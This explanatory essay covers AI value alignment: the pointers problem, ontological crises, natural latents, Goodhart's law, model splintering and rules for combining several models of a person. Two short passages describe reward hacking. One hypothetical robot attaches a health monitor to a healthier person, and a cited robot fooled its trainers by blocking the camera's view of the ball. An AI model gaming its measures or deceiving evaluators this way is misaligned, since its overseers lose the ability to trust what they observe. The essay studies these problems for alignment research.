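Finding an internal state that correlates with a value would not be enough to show that a model contains that value. *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively* (2025) studies language models playing a game, and looks for the internal unit most strongly correlated with each quantity of interest, such as uncertainty. With thousands of units to choose from, the best match may correlate partly by chance, and the model may not use it. The paper also examines the model's own choices, not those of a person it is predicting.

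Centaur can predict people's choices in many experiments, and Yun and colleagues' study shows that programs can describe people's values with modest accuracy. Neither result is evidence that a program predicts a person's choices by using a variable for her values. None of these studies tested for such a variable, so one may still exist.

A suitable test would need records from many parts of people's lives, including what they believed at the time. Suppose researchers trained a program on such records and found a variable that seemed to stand for Ann's concern for her health. They could increase it and see whether the program predicted that she would go to bed earlier, take the stairs more often and drink less caffeine. They could then change the records so that Ann believed black tea was good for her. If the variable stood for her concern for her health, increasing it should now make the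 program predict that she would drink more black tea. If increasing it lowered the prediction whatever Ann believed, the variable would stand for something narrower, such as a habit of avoiding tea.

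## How could an AI system be directed at values that only some models contain?

Suppose researchers ran such a test and found a variable that represented Ann's concern for her health. They could then tell her household robot to make her healthy. But "health" is an idea in Ann's model of the world, and the robot's model may be very different. It might track her blood pressure, hormones and hours of sleep without any variable that matches what she means by "health".

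Wentworth calls this the pointers problem. Ann's ideas seem to her to point to real things, and the robot has to find out what those things are, if they exist at all. The problem arises in five steps:

1. Ann cares about how things are, not just how they look to her. If the robot tricked her into thinking her sister was well, she wouldn't have what she wanted.
2. The things she cares about, such as health, are latent variables in her own model.
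3. A robot that predicts the world better than she does will probably use other variables.
4. The robot's goal therefore needs a translation from her variables into its own.
5. A good translation may not exist. If Ann cares about the happiness of ghosts, nothing in an accurate model corresponds to it.

The robot could avoid translating by using Ann's model, but then it would make all her mistakes.

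Showing people possible outcomes and asking which they prefer can mislead an AI system, because people may not see everything that matters to them. *The Pointers Problem* describes a system that shows people pictures from different possible worlds. One world contains a genocide, but hardly any of its pictures show it, so people rank that world highly. The system may conclude that people only mind seeing mass graves in the news. Asking people to rank the system's actions isn't much better, because they can't foresee all the effects. Some actions might not fit into their model at all, just as genetic engineering wouldn't have fitted into anyone's a thousand years ago.

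### What happens when a model changes?

A system can have this problem even if its programmers define its goal perfectly in the system's own terms. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, imagines a system that has learned classical physics and has to keep part of a room at a certain temperature, a goal that depends on how atoms move. If the system then adopts a quantum model, in which atoms are neither basic nor clearly defined, it may no longer be able to tell which states are good. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis.

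His solution is to translate each state in the new model back into the old one. The translation φ gives the probability that a new state j corresponds to an old state i, and the new state gets the value

U_new(j) = Σ φ(i | j) × U_old(i), summed over all old states i.

He chooses φ, together with a translation in the other direction, so that each model can reproduce the other's predictions as closely as possible.

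In de Blanc's example, an agent models its surroundings as a corridor with four places. It can detect whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and its goal is to be at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five places. De Blanc's program matched each new end with the corresponding old end, the new second place with the old second, and the new fourth with the old third. It divided the new middle place about equally between the old second and third places. The agent should therefore still go to the right end.

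This case is easy because the agent can see the right end under either model. Suppose its goal had been to stand in the third of the four places. The same translation gives the new fourth place a value of 1 and the new middle place a value of about 0.5. The old third place was both next to the right end, like the new fourth place, and two steps from the left end, like the new middle place. The original goal doesn't specify which of these mattered, so the translation resolves an ambiguity that the programmers never considered.

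de Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models. A programmer could avoid the crisis by defining the goal in terms of the system's sensors, which stay the same when its model changes. He rejects this because we want the system to change the world, and it might tamper with its sensors instead. A robot that only had to keep a health monitor showing good numbers could attach the monitor to someone healthier than Ann.

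### Whose concepts should the system use?

Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, gives an example closer to human values in his clarifications of *The Pointers Problem*. Suppose people want to eliminate depression but can think of it only as a single condition. An AI system models it as many problems that make each other worse, such as poor sleep, tiredness and low mood, and has no variable for depression itself. Demski says that many psychologists think of depression this way. We don't want the system to merely convince people that they are cured, or to adopt their crude model and treat their depression badly as a result.

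Wentworth suggests finding the most faithful translation between the two models. Demski replies that even the best translation may be poor, in which case the system should not act on it. He argues that a system should use models that the people concerned believe are good at tracking the things they care about. For example, a patient might believe that a distinguished psychiatrist can judge how depressed she is better than she can herself.

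So human concepts remain the standard, even if the system has other concepts that predict better. The system may improve on Ann's idea of health, but only in ways she would endorse.

An earlier version of this proposal alarmed some readers because it seems to make a clever system rely on foolish human beliefs. Demski answers that nothing is lost if Ann trusts the robot's model, because her own way of forming beliefs will lead her to accept its conclusions. If she doesn't trust it, she has good reason to object to plans based on it. She wouldn't want a robot to act on its belief that the moon is made of blue cheese, even if it shared all her goals. Demski means the way of forming beliefs that Ann would endorse on reflection, not whatever a brain scan might reveal, so his proposal is only as definite as the results of her reflection.

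Demski also makes the ghost example harder. A man says that he is honest, works hard and refrains from murdering his relatives because these things please the ghosts of his ancestors. Then he learns that there are no ghosts. He could keep his values and drop the explanation. He could drop everything he had justified by ghosts and keep only simple pleasures, such as dancing. Or he could try to work out which values he would have had anyway. The first reaction seems the most likely, because most people's love for their families doesn't depend on how they explain it. But Demski's man doesn't trust his first reaction and would need help thinking it through, so a robot couldn't work out what he wants just by predicting that reaction correctly.

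*Locating values in the space of possibilities* asks how far caring can be separated, even in principle, from the way someone divides up the possibilities. If the two can't be separated at all, a robot would have to adopt some of Ann's concepts to adopt her goals.

### Which variables are sure to carry over?

Sometimes we can be certain that a translation exists. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) considers two agents whose models make the same predictions about two parts of the world but may explain them with different latent variables. The paper proves exactly when one agent can be sure that her variable is a function of the other's.

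Suppose Ann pours two cups from a pot that contains either black tea or rooibos. She fills each cup without regard to the other, so what kind of tea is in the pot is the only thing that connects them. This variable meets two conditions:

- **Mediation:** once we know the kind of tea, nothing else about one cup tells us anything about the other.
- **Redundancy:** we can find out the kind of tea from either cup alone.

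Wentworth and Lorell call a variable that meets both conditions a natural latent.

Now suppose that the robot has no concept of tea and explains the cups with some other variable, perhaps a list of chemicals in the pot. All we require is that this variable also meets the mediation condition. Could it leave open which kind of tea is in the pot? Suppose that for one of its values, the chance of black tea is q. Given that value, the cups are independent, so the chance that one contains black tea and the other rooibos is

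2 × q × (1 − q).

But two cups from the same pot never differ in this way, so this must be zero, and q must be 0 or 1. So each value of the robot's variable determines the kind of tea, even though the robot has no word for it.

The redundancy condition is necessary too. The robot could use a full description of either cup as its variable, because once it knows everything about one cup, it has nothing more to learn from that cup about the other. If Ann's variable has to be a function of whichever variable the robot uses, she must be able to work hers out from either cup alone. So Ann has the guarantee if and only if her variable is a natural latent.

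The theorem still works when the conditions hold only approximately. In another example, Carol doesn't know how biased a coin is, and thinks every bias equally likely. She tosses it 1,000 times, notes whether most tosses were heads, and then tosses it 1,000 more times. The second batch nearly always has the same majority as the first, so knowing the second batch leaves an average uncertainty of only 0.058 bits about the first batch's majority, compared with 1 bit for a fair toss. The theorem guarantees that the coin's bias determines that majority to within about 0.12 bits.

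Wentworth and Lorell point out that natural latents don't always exist. The agents must also agree about what they will observe and how to divide it into parts. And a guarantee that a translation exists doesn't provide a way to find it.

### Do values meet the conditions?

Some of the things people care about probably appear in many different models of the world. If Ann wants her bedroom to be cool, a robot can find the temperature from the air in almost any part of the room. *The Pointers Problem* similarly argues that even an alien could notice that examining one tree gives it information about others.

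Depression and health are less promising. If poor sleep directly causes tiredness, the two will be correlated even among people who are equally depressed, so depression won't meet the mediation condition. Health may not meet the redundancy condition, since we can't learn much about Ann's knees from her lungs.

The robot also has to know how much Ann cares about each thing, which is a variable in a model of Ann. If we divide the evidence into what she drinks and when she goes to bed, the redundancy condition requires either record alone to show how much she cares about her health. Similar choices meet this condition well, because any 500 of her choices between tea and coffee will show that she prefers tea. Different kinds of evidence meet it poorly, and they hardly agreed in Bagaïni and colleagues' data on risk-taking.

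The mediation condition is also hard to satisfy. Ann's mood and working hours affect both her drinks and her bedtimes, so the two will be correlated even if we know exactly how much she cares about her health. We could add her mood and working hours to the variable, but then we would have to recover those from her drinks too, so each addition makes the other condition harder to satisfy.

Wentworth and Lorell's *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter* claims that a person's values exist if they give a short description of her reward signals. This condition is weaker than requiring that Ann's values be recoverable from her mornings alone, because a set of values could shorten the description of all her rewards even if nobody could recover it that way.

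So a few broad facts about Ann may come close to meeting both conditions, such as her strong dislike of being burned, which we could learn from how she cooks, how she runs a bath or what she tells her doctor. The exact weight she gives to sleep over tea almost certainly doesn't. Where the conditions aren't met, no theorem guarantees a translation, but one may still exist. Wentworth and Lorell note that babies learn words from a handful of examples, and that neural networks seem to contain many concepts people can recognise. A robot that learned from human writing may well have a concept close to Ann's idea of health.

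### When good models disagree

Steiner thinks several models of Ann are equally good, which would be a problem for the robot even with a perfect translation. He connects this with Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop tracking what it measured once someone optimises it. For example, if trainers reward dolphins for each piece of litter they collect, the dolphins learn to tear litter into smaller pieces.

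People who worry about AI systems often apply Goodhart's law by assuming that a person has one set of true values. On this view, a system learns an approximation of those values, optimises it, and reaches an outcome that scores well on the approximation but badly on the true values. *Goodhart* calls this picture Absolute Goodhart. It makes the task look hopeless, because the system has to learn the true values almost exactly and any error could be disastrous.

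Steiner proposes a different picture, Relative Goodhart, in which we can only compare models of a person with each other. Optimisation fails when a system pursues what Ann values according to one model and produces results that are bad according to other reasonable models of her. The models agree about her ordinary days because they were built to explain them. But the outcomes that score highest in one model will often be strange ones that the models were not built to explain, so the models may disagree about them.

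One advantage of this picture is that we can measure the problem by calculating how much two models disagree, whereas nobody can calculate how far a model is from true values that nobody knows. But agreement is only reassuring if the models are different enough. If every model in the robot's collection counts Ann's craving for caffeine as something she wants, they will all agree on giving her more.

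In his slides *“Generalised” models*, Armstrong uses the term “model splintering” for what happens to a single idea in such cases. One of his examples is a Croatian communist in the 1980s who is also a Yugoslav nationalist. While Yugoslavia existed, he could be loyal to Croatia, to communism and to Yugoslavia at once. When the country broke up, he would have had to choose among them, and his earlier opinions might not have settled the choice.

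His simplest example involves red cubes and blue eggs. Suppose a robot has learned to collect the cubes and leave the eggs. It could be scoring each object by

α × (1 if it is red) + (1 − α) × (1 if it is a cube).

A red cube scores 1 and a blue egg scores 0 whatever α is, so the robot's training doesn't reveal α. The first red egg will score α, which could be anything from 0 to 1. Similarly, if someone invented the one-hour sleep pill, it would separate Ann's reasons for going to bed early, which are rest and quiet.

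Armstrong thinks a system should watch for such moments, and then ask someone or act more cautiously. Asking Ann will solve the problem if she already knows whether she would take the pill. If she has never had a view, she may invent an answer on the spot, and the robot can't treat it as a report of what she wanted before.

Asking people also fails when they can't see what the system is doing. *Goodhart* mentions an experiment in which people tried to train a robot, by judging its performance, to pick up a ball. The robot fooled them by putting its hand between the camera and the ball.

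### Ten ratings of a meal

A robot with several models of Ann needs a rule for combining them. We can compare some rules by adding three meals to Steiner's example, which is meal A below.

| Meal | Ratings from the ten models | Average | Median | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Nine give 2, one gives 1,000 | 101.8 | 2 | 2 |
| B | All give 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| C | Nine give 9, one gives 1 | 8.2 | 9 | 1 |
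| D | Nine give 8, one gives −1,000 | −92.8 | 8 | −1,000 |

If the choice is only between A and B, a robot that averages the ratings will serve A, and one that uses the median or the lowest rating will serve B. Most people would surely choose B. Averaging suits someone who thinks one of the ten models is the right one. Steiner doesn't think so, and one of his suggestions is to lower a meal's score when the models disagree about it.

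The average becomes less reliable as the robot searches through more meals. Suppose that each model independently gives a rating of 1,000 to one meal in every thousand, for no good reason. Among 10 meals, there is about a 10% chance that at least one has such a rating. Among 1,000 meals, at least one almost certainly does, so a robot that averages will nearly always serve a meal that one model has rated absurdly. The median would hardly ever go wrong, because five models would have to give the same meal an absurd rating. But if all the models came from the same data, five of them might well make the same mistake.

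The median also has a serious fault. In a choice between B and D, it selects D even though one model gives D a terrible rating, perhaps because only that model accounts for an allergy. Comparing meals by their lowest rating avoids this, but then a very low rating from one model can rule out any meal. With all four meals available, the average selects A, the median C and the lowest rating B. Under the lowest-rating rule, the robot would serve B instead of C because one model rates C low, although nine of the ten models rate C above B.

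All three rules also assume that the models use the same scale. If the tenth model's ratings are in hundredths, its 1,000 means 10, and the average for meal A is only 2.8. We don't know how to convert ratings between models that describe a person in different terms, such as Steiner's models for dancing and for sugar, and Steiner lists this among his unsolved problems. The robot could ignore the numbers and compare each pair of meals by majority vote across the models, but the results can form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

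Nobody has experience of a new medicine or a new way of living, so models built from people's past behaviour will often give conflicting evaluations of it. A cautious system will then leave things as they are, even if the new option is good. Steiner accepts that avoiding everything unfamiliar could be a serious drawback if we want a system to make very large changes. A reader added that sometimes every option is unfamiliar, because the future differs from the past and people want AI systems to invent new technologies. Then even a system following the most cautious rule has to choose between options that the models can't evaluate well.

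Steiner proposes that the system learn how cautious to be from people's meta-preferences. He examines three ways to make AI systems safer (close supervision, avoiding large effects and imitating human reasoning) and finds that all three depend on learning these meta-preferences. Even a system that imitates people "but better" needs a way to decide what counts as better reasoning.

### Could a system aim at something other than values?

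Turchin would have AI systems follow commands and existing laws instead. If Ann says "bring me some tea", the robot doesn't need to know why she wants it or how much it matters to her. But "tea" still refers to something in her model, and the robot has to know whether decaffeinated tea counts. Mistakes with a narrow instruction like this are usually small and Ann can correct them, but a broad one, such as "make me healthier", leaves the robot with almost the whole problem of working out what she values.

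Another option is to direct the system at shared norms. In most current methods of training language models on human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and the system learns to produce the kind they prefer. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) objects that this gives the system a fixed snapshot of preferences, which it keeps following as people and circumstances change. The paper also repeats an argument that the people comparing answers are judging whether something is a good answer of its kind, not reporting what users want. If so, these systems already learn norms to some extent, though nobody has checked that the norms are the right ones.

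Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that rational people needn't behave as though they were maximising a single score, and that theories of rational choice don't determine which preferences are acceptable. They propose aligning each AI system with standards suited to its social role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, and having everyone affected negotiate those standards.

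People already rely on roles in this way. Ann's pharmacist knows that he should check the dose, warn her about side effects and keep her prescriptions private. He can do this without knowing how she weighs sleep against tea, and he can do the same for customers who value very different things. A robot with a similar role wouldn't have to choose between ten models of Ann.

An AI system directed at negotiated standards would still have to translate them. "Harm", "privacy" and "consent" are variables in people's models, as "health" is, and they can splinter too. Someone who agreed to a blood test before anyone could read DNA didn't clearly consent to having her genes read. A court or a committee can decide in public how to extend a splintered standard, whereas a robot that extends Ann's values has to guess, and she may never learn what it guessed. The proposal also moves some of the difficulty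 to the negotiations, since people can't negotiate without some idea of what they want. But they can speak for themselves there, and they can agree on a rule for different reasons.

Roles are less helpful when a system does something that no role covers. If a pharmacist offers Ann the one-hour sleep pill, the standards of his profession can require him to explain the risks and let her decide. But they give little guidance on whether an AI system that can invent thousands of new drugs should have invented that one.
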